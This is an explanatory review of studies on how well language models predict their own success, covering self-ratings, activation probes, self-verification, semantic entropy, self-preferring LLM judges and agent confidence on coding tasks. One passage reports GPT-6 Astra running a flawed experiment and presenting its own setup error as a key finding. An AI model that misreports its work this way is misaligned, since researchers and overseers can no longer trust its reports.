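A model's ratings of effort and its own ability may be more useful than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science and reading other people's emotions. After each answer, the model rated seven qualities from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the question required and its own ability. Effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. But the models gave these ratings after answering, so the results don't show how well the same ratings would predict success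 in advance.

The researchers tested advance judgement in a separate experiment on the harder tasks. They prompted six of the models to reflect on one or more of these qualities and then either answer or abstain. The first column of the table below gives accuracy on all questions, and the other columns give accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

| Model | Must answer | May abstain, no reflection | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on effort | Reflects on confidence, effort and ability |
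|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Claude gained 4.2 points from reflecting on effort rather than confidence. DeepSeek had the next largest gain, 1.2 points, and Llama did slightly worse. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed because it almost never abstained, even though its ratings beforehand gave some indication of which questions it would fail.

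Claude may have been more accurate after reflecting on effort simply because it answered fewer questions. The paper's F1 scores allow a rough check. F1 combines the share of abstentions that avoided a wrong answer with the share of wrong answers that the model avoided. It was 0.49 after Claude reflected on confidence and 0.59 after it reflected on effort. If reflecting didn't change the answers themselves, Claude answered about 74% of the questions in the first case and 67% in the second, and nearly all the extra questions it declined would have been failures. This suggests that reflecting on effort helped Claude choose which questions to decline, as well as making it decline more of them.

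The same calculation doesn't work when Claude reflects on all three qualities, because the result is more correct answers than Claude gave when it had to answer every question. So some of the rise to 41.5% probably came from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

### Reading an estimate from the model's activations

A developer who can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can use them to predict success instead of asking the model. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one that predicts success from the question alone. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, then let the model answer. They averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right (*μ*₁) and wrong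 (*μ*₀). The difference between the averages, *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, gives a direction from failure towards success.

For a new question with activations *h*, the score is

(*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the activations look more like those for questions the model answered correctly. The score is not a probability, but a developer could convert it to one using past outcomes. The probe performed robustly with as few as 160 training questions, and computing the score takes very little work compared with generating an answer.

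The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on other subjects. They compared the probes with the model's stated confidence and with a text-only predictor, which was also trained on the model's TriviaQA results but took as input a numerical summary of the question from a separate embedding model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models.

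| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On factual questions, the activations contained much more information than the model's stated confidence. The text-only predictor was better than the probe on TriviaQA for the other five models, but it usually transferred less well to new subjects. Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt urged them to answer. Those questions had even lower probe scores than the ones the models answered incorrectly, which suggests that the direction is related to the model's decision to abstain.

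### Recall and reasoning

The trivia probe did no better than chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Activations can still contain information about success in mathematics, however. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics questions and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The trivia probe evidently misses a signal that a probe can learn from mathematics questions, so a developer would need training questions that resemble the tasks the system will face.

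Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the information was still present in a form the linear probe could not use. Another likely reason for the drop is that the outcome depends more on steps the model has not yet taken. If so, advance checks may become less accurate for the models that spend the most computation on an attempt.

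Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a related pattern in the ratings their models gave after answering. The ratings predicted failure better on tasks that mainly require recall or recognition than on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on recall tasks, and ratings of effort on reasoning tasks. Differences in difficulty did not explain the gap in predictability, although among reasoning tasks, failures were easier to predict on the easier ones. It is less certain that the same gap exists for ratings given before an attempt, because a model that has just answered can also draw on how the attempt went.

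### Self-knowledge or perceived difficulty?

A model could make useful forecasts without any information about itself. Obscure names and long chains of calculation are hard for most models, so a model that recognises them can rank tasks by difficulty fairly well. Its forecasts would go wrong where its own abilities are unusual. In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task involving authentication over a network connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the two forecasts differed in the right direction. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once.

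Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, looked for self-knowledge in models' choices rather than their stated probabilities. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on similar questions, then tries to maximize the team's score by either answering each new question itself or passing it to the teammate. Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. He controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could read from the question or its description, such as topic, length and, for one set of questions, human difficulty ratings.

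After these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Signs of difficulty often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own results did. The models also misused these signs. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

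The 0.3 figure probably understates what the models can detect, because one right or wrong answer is a crude measure of confidence. Ackerman therefore also measured how widely each model had spread its probability across the answer options in the earlier test, and the correlation between this spread and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Factual and reasoning questions did not differ significantly on either measure, so the pattern in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' later ratings may not apply to advance decisions.

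The format of the questions can also affect the result. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. When the factual questions became multiple-choice, some of the models that had failed succeeded. Seeing the options lets a model weigh them before it decides whether to delegate, so a multiple-choice test may overstate how well it can predict its success on open questions.

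In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own success that another model's activations lack. They had two models read the same question, trained a probe on each model's activations, and used both probes to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across all questions, the probe on the first model's own activations had little or no advantage. The three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that in effect predicts the second model's success will usually be right about the first.

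On the questions where the two models' results differed, each model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its success on factual questions, and no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew through the model's layers, which fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved something from memory. Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe transferred better than a predictor given only a summary of the question. Given the result above, this may be because activations contain a better measure of difficulty, which a different language model could also supply.

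Other controls rule out simpler explanations but don't settle this one. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on how students had done. Their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did, and agreed with those ratings less as the model's reasoning effort increased. The probes therefore detect more than how hard people find a problem, but they could be detecting how hard models in general find it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own effort still predicted failure after controlling for the length of the question and response and, separately, for outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. The models again gave their ratings after answering, so the ratings may reflect the attempt rather than prior self-knowledge.

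A model's stated confidence can change when its ability does not. Xu and colleagues found that models reported higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed similar. A new instruction about the assistant's role could therefore shift its confidence estimates, so a developer should keep the prompt fixed after calibrating them.

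It is unclear whether self-knowledge improves as models do. Ackerman found stronger evidence of it in newer models. But *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of what they and others know, found that scores on its self-knowledge task did not correlate with general ability or release date.

For some kinds of deferral, a good measure of shared difficulty is enough. A system that abstains only needs to predict whether it is likely to fail, and a much stronger model or a human expert may succeed on tasks that most models find hard. Shared difficulty is less useful when the system escalates to a model of similar ability. If the two models fail on mostly the same questions, a system that relies on shared difficulty will hand over tasks that the second model is also likely to get wrong. Escalation is useful on tasks where the two models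 differ. On questions where models differed, the probes of Ashuach and colleagues were much less accurate than on the full set.

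## How well can a model judge an answer it has already given?

After a model answers, a check can examine the answer as well as the question. The check is more informative the more often it passes right answers compared with wrong ones. In the worked example, the later check passed 90% of right results and 30% of wrong ones, so a pass raised the chance of being right from 50% to 75%. If a check shares the model's misconceptions and passes 80% of wrong results, while still passing 90% of right ones, a pass raises the chance to only 53%.

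Several common checks use only the model that wrote the answer. The system can look at the probability the model gave the answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, or have it answer again and see whether the answers agree. These checks can reveal uncertainty, but they can't supply a fact the model lacks. To get new evidence, the system needs another model with different knowledge or an outside test, such as running the code or checking the proof.

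### Answer likelihood

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and picking one. If the developer has access to these probabilities, they come free with the answer. For an answer *y* made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the log-probability of the whole answer to question *x* is

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log P(*t*ⱼ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ⱼ₋₁).

A low probability for an answer can mean that the model had other answers nearly as probable, which the question alone would not show, or that the answer is long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, while a single token with a probability of 0.6 stays at 0.6. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens and converting back to probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.6, which reverses the order. The probability can also be low because the model divides it between different wordings of the same claim, such as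 "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes implicit measures of this kind from the confidence a model states when asked, and treats stated confidence as the true test of whether a model can judge itself. A developer who only wants to know when to defer can use whichever measure ranks the answers better.

### Self-verification

In self-verification, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. This gives the measure that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Because it takes a second call to the model, it should give the developer more information than the likelihood does. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult school science,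 and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Phalod used the models' probabilities rather than generated text. It computed the likelihood of each option and took the highest as the model's answer, with that option's share of the total as the confidence. One version used the average log-probability per token and another used the sum. Phalod then asked the same model whether the answer chosen by the average was "True" or "False", and used the probability of "True" as the self-verification score. The table gives AUROCs for the default wording of that request.

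| Questions | Model | Average likelihood | Self-verification | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
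| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On the science questions, self-verification was much better than average likelihood for three of the five models, but average likelihood was barely better than chance. The other two models, TinyLlama and DeepSeek, answered only about 28% of these questions correctly, close to what guessing among four options would give, so they may have known too little to check their answers. DeepSeek was also at a disadvantage because it was trained to reason at length before answering, which this test didn't allow.

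On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beat self-verification for every model. TinyLlama's self-verification score of 0.36 was worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. The wording of the request also mattered more. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit of the answer, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

Suppose a developer will accept at most 10% errors among released answers. With Qwen-7B, the system could answer 46% of the science questions using self-verification, 33% using summed likelihood and 1% using average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 12% using summed likelihood and less than 1% using either other score.

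The comparison with summed likelihood is imperfect because summed likelihood sometimes selects a different option, and Phalod graded it on its own selections. Summed likelihood can therefore do well by selecting better answers as well as by judging them better. For Phi-2 on the science questions, self-verification had the higher AUROC, but when the model answered 80% of the questions, summed likelihood had the lower error rate (33% against 39%). Self-verification also made calibration worse in some settings where it improved the ranking, so a developer would still need to rescale its probabilities.

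Phalod suggests that a model may notice weak reasoning but miss a fluent but false answer. A model that chose a popular misconception because it seemed true will probably find it true again when asked to judge its answer. The two question sets differ in other ways too, so the results don't establish this as the cause.

Much stronger models can also accept their own plausible mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Rereading the report would not necessarily have exposed the error, because the conclusion fitted the data and Astra needed to check the experiment's setup.

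### Agreement and semantic entropy

If a model is unsure, it may give different answers when asked again. At the price of generating several answers, a system can measure how much they vary. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures variation in meaning rather than wording. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, usually by having a language model check whether each one implies the other. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*, then

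semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

The original version adds up the likelihoods of the answers in each group to get *p*(*c*). A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples instead, so it doesn't need token probabilities.

Suppose a system asks a model five times for the capital of Australia and gets "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". These five strings have two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Treating each string as a separate answer would give ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest possible value for five samples. If all five answers meant the same thing, the semantic entropy would be zero.

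It would also be zero if the model answered "Sydney" all five times. Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. More samples would not help, because they would repeat the same answer.

Semantic entropy is also the same for every answer to a question. In the example, it is 0.67 whether the system is about to release "Canberra" or "Sydney", so it can't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question. The share of samples that agree with a particular answer can separate them, since it is 60% for "Canberra" and 40% for "Sydney".

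Drawing the answers from different models makes a shared mistake less likely. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had several small models answer each query and scored each answer by its average similarity to the others. The system kept the highest-scoring answer, or passed the query to Llama 3.1 70B if that score was low. The researchers compared this with cascades that used a single small model's token probabilities, limiting each system to 40% of the computation the large model would need to answer every query.

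On SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, the agreement method scored 84.3%, compared with 82.3% for the best token-probability cascade and 82.7% for the large model alone. On TriviaQA, where models answer from memory, the agreement method scored lowest, at 75.0%, compared with 77.6% for the best such cascade and 80.7% for the large model. One possible reason is that every model can search the passage on SQuAD, while a small model may lack the facts needed for TriviaQA, so its disagreement is weak evidence about whether a better-informed model is right. Some of the gain on SQuAD came from choosing the best of several answers rather than from better decisions about when to escalate.

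### Another model as judge

A system can also use a separate model to grade the answer. This helps most when the judge has knowledge that the first model lacks. Ashuach and colleagues found that models of similar size tend to fail on the same questions. A judge of similar ability may therefore often miss the first model's errors. A stronger judge should catch more of them, but the system could sometimes have that stronger model answer the question instead.

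Models acting as judges also tend to favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model that overrates its own report could therefore release work that a human colleague would send back.

A strong model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so a test for bias has to account for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this on medical questions by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the bias. Hiding which model wrote each answer wouldn't help much either, since revealing this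 slightly reduced the bias. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own, so a developer who wants an independent judge should choose one from a different family than the model being judged.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse.

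Models seem to favour their own answers partly because they have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using models of matched capability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers after the correction.

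A model may accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own style or because it can't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the first case, a different model of the same ability could do better. In the second, the system needs a more capable judge or an outside test.

### External tests

Running code tests what it does, regardless of how convincing it looks. In the engineer's case, a reviewing agent gave a failing patch a 92% chance of success. A test that reproduced the login error would have shown whether the patch fixed it.

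A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose half of an agent's patches are right, and a set of tests catches 80% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. A patch that fails is certainly wrong, but one that passes still has a 17% chance of being wrong. The tests may not cover the case that the patch breaks, and a developer can reduce this risk only by writing tests for more cases.

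Tests that the model writes itself are a less independent check on its code. If a user asks for a discount after tax and the model applies it before tax, its tests may check for the same wrong total, and the code would pass them all. Running those tests still catches crashes and slips, but not a misunderstanding of the request.

A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, is stricter because it rejects an invalid argument even if it is persuasive. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question, for instance by leaving out a condition or adding one that makes the problem easier. Someone still has to compare the two, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

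Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a meeting summary or medical advice, can't be run like code to see whether it works. A system often has to rely instead on the model's own confidence or on a judge.

### Before and after on short questions

Answering questions can make a model's estimate of its own score less accurate. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had chatbots and people play three games. They named the objects in sketches, guessed whether the answers to trivia questions were above or below a given number, and compared figures about a university that were not on the internet. After a practice round with feedback, the players predicted how many of the remaining questions they would get right. They then answered those questions without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

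The table gives averages over 30 runs of the sketch game and 100 runs of each other game. "Error" is the average gap between a player's estimate and its score in the same run.

| Game | Chatbot | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Sketches (20) | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
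| Trivia (22) | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Trivia (22) | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| University (30) | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| University (30) | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| University (30) | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
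| University (30) | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

In eight of the ten cases, the chatbots raised their estimates after answering, though two of ChatGPT's increases were tiny. The error grew significantly in six cases and fell in three. Sonnet's higher estimate on trivia was more accurate only because its first one had been too low. Haiku was the only chatbot to lower its estimates, and both times the new estimate was closer to its score. People estimated their sketch scores more accurately after playing, and their estimates did not become significantly less accurate in any game.

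Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on hard questions, though on easy ones the higher estimates after answering could be more accurate. In both studies, answering seems to raise confidence whether or not the answers are right. This may be because the model has just produced a series of fluent answers and has no feedback to contradict them. Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack the experience of difficulty, such as struggling to remember a name, that people use to judge how they did.

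These comparisons use totals, so they measure overconfidence but not how well a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. The chatbots also rated their confidence in each answer as they went, and these ratings had AUROCs of about 0.75 for sketches, 0.48 to 0.65 for trivia and 0.52 to 0.58 for the university questions. Some of Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did better on factual questions before the model had answered, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.88. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good signal before an answer can be more useful than a stated percentage afterwards. The chatbots date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

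### When seeing the answer should help

How much a later check could improve on an advance check depends on how much a model's answers to the same question vary. If the model's chance of success is *p*, a perfect advance check has an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. A perfect later check scores zero. If the model always gives the same answer, *p* is 0 or 1, and both checks score zero.

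Real advance checks make mistakes, so a later check can also be useful on questions where the answer never varies. An advance check might give a 90% chance of success on a question that the model always gets wrong. The model would probably repeat this overestimate if asked again, but a test or a better-informed judge could correct it.

A model can sometimes find new evidence in its own answer if checking is easier than solving. Finding the factors of 391 takes searching, but once a model has proposed 17 and 23, it only has to multiply them to check. A date of birth can't be checked by calculation. Unless the date conflicts with other information the model has learned, the model can only go back to the same memory that produced it, so a reliable check would need an outside source.

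## Which timing works better for long agent tasks?

Neither timing is clearly better for long agent tasks. The most direct comparison slightly favours asking before the attempt, but it is too small to settle the question. In some other studies, agents judged finished work much more accurately than work in progress, especially where failures left visible signs. Estimates made partway through a run have been the least useful. They mostly reflect how hard the task is, which the system could have estimated without starting.

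### Before and after on 100 coding tasks

The engineer's bug report illustrates an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, with runs lasting up to about 15 minutes. As in the engineer's case, the estimates came from a separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, even when reviewing the finished patch. The "bug hunt" columns show its estimates when the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

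| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after an ordinary review, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the advantage of asking early is only suggestive. GPT's 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after, while Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. The agreement between the models adds little evidence. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all favor the same timing a quarter of the time, and these three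 share the same tasks and prompts. In the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, Kaddour and colleagues write that asking early "achieves better discrimination", but in the full paper they write, more accurately, that it "tends to".

The models' overconfidence is much clearer than the difference between timings. After an ordinary review, GPT estimated that 73% of its patches would succeed, but only 35% did. Gemini overestimated by 55 percentage points and Claude by 34. Asking for estimates before the attempt didn't solve this. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from one task to another.

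These errors would mainly cause a system to defer too rarely. Suppose it released every patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 70%. Across the three models, it would release 72% of the failing patches after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug hunt. The later check in the worked example let through only 30% of wrong results.

### Why a finished patch can mislead

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer, who then focuses less on what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the attempt, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying software, and the agent had no outside reference for it. The finished patch contained a name that looked reasonable, and the reviewer's estimate rose to 82%, but the patch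 failed.

A general preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT averaged 74% confidence in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini averaged 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both models overestimated the other's patches as well as their own.

If reassurance is the problem, telling the reviewer to look for faults should help. It did in one case from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where a patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The patch failed, but the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the reply, and gave it 25%.

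Over all 100 tasks, bug-hunting reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on patches that passed (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), so it didn't help tell them apart. Rescaling reduces calibration error more and doesn't need the longer review. It cut the error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01.

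Bug-hunting may have given the other two models real information. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on passing ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, but neither model's gap between failing and passing patches was statistically significant. Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64, the same as before the attempt, so for Claude even the more expensive review was no better than asking early at separating successes from failures.

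A developer could also take the lower of two estimates, one made before the attempt and one after an ordinary review. This reduced the calibration error to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but the AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.54, slightly worse than with the ordinary review alone. The method reduces overconfidence because it can never raise an estimate. Asking several models is no substitute for better evidence either. With 50% as the dividing line between predicting success and failure, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

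### Estimates part way through a run

Kaddour and colleagues also had an assessor read the record of each run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 50% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
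| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The assessors' confidence fell as the runs went on, but at each checkpoint their average estimates for successful and failing runs were within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 points on failing ones. A system that escalated whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted many successful runs.

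Claude's average estimate was 17% at the last checkpoint and 61% once the patch was complete. The midway assessor saw the agent's false starts and had instructions to look for signs of confusion, while the final reviewer saw only the finished patch. This fits the idea that a finished patch is reassuring, although the change in instructions could also explain some of the increase.

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had five OpenAI and five Claude models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems. After every tool call, each model estimated its own chance of success. After submitting its answer, it reflected on the answer and gave a final estimate.

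All the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning got better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models improved at first, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which made those tasks easier to distinguish, but it slowly rose to a similar level on tasks they would fail. After reflecting on the submitted answer, several of them regained much of the ranking accuracy they had lost.

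Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Every model overestimated its success, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident during the run. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at forecasting than those that did not, although the researchers had expected reasoning to help agents notice and correct mistakes.

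### Why the two experiments differ

Kaddour and colleagues found a slight advantage for asking early, while Barkan and colleagues found that several models did better later. However, Kaddour's advance assessor could explore the code before giving an estimate, while Barkan's models gave their first estimate after a single tool call. Some of the later improvement in Barkan's study may therefore have come from getting to know the code, which an assessor can also do before the task is attempted.

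The late estimates were also based on different information. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could draw on the whole run, including the results of any tests they had run. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer had the patch and the code but could not test them. Both differences favour the late estimate in Barkan and colleagues' experiment and the early estimate in Kaddour and colleagues'.

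The two experiments used different assessors, which may explain why confidence fell in one and rose for the Sonnet models in the other. An outsider looking for confusion has no stake in the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. It also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate. The models and tasks differed between the experiments too, so the results can't show which difference mattered most.

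Despite these differences, the Claude models showed a similar pattern in both experiments. Their ranking was better early in the run than late, and it partly recovered once they had a finished result to examine.

### Tests on other models

The closest replication on other models, *Last Step Matters*, covers research tasks instead of coding. It tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. Each agent gave a confidence score at every step. The average AUROC of these scores was about 0.60 halfway through the run, still below 0.70 when the run was 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the final answer.

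These agents often changed direction. An agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador might search for ambassadors, give up, and start again from a Nobel laureate the headmaster had taught. Its confidence during the abandoned search is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be right. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, agents switched direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. The correlation between an agent's confidence and its success was below 0.15 before its last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

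Research questions that ask an agent to identify a person from clues may suit a final check, because the agent can compare the person it names with every clue. A software patch may be harder to check at the end, since it can look right and still fail in a case nobody has tried.

On SWE-bench Verified, four other models were much better at judging their finished patches than the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.76 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, these models wrote each patch in a single call instead of working through a long run, and the researchers did not ask for estimates beforehand. The result shows that a model's judgement of its finished code can be useful, but not that it works better than an advance estimate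 on long tasks.

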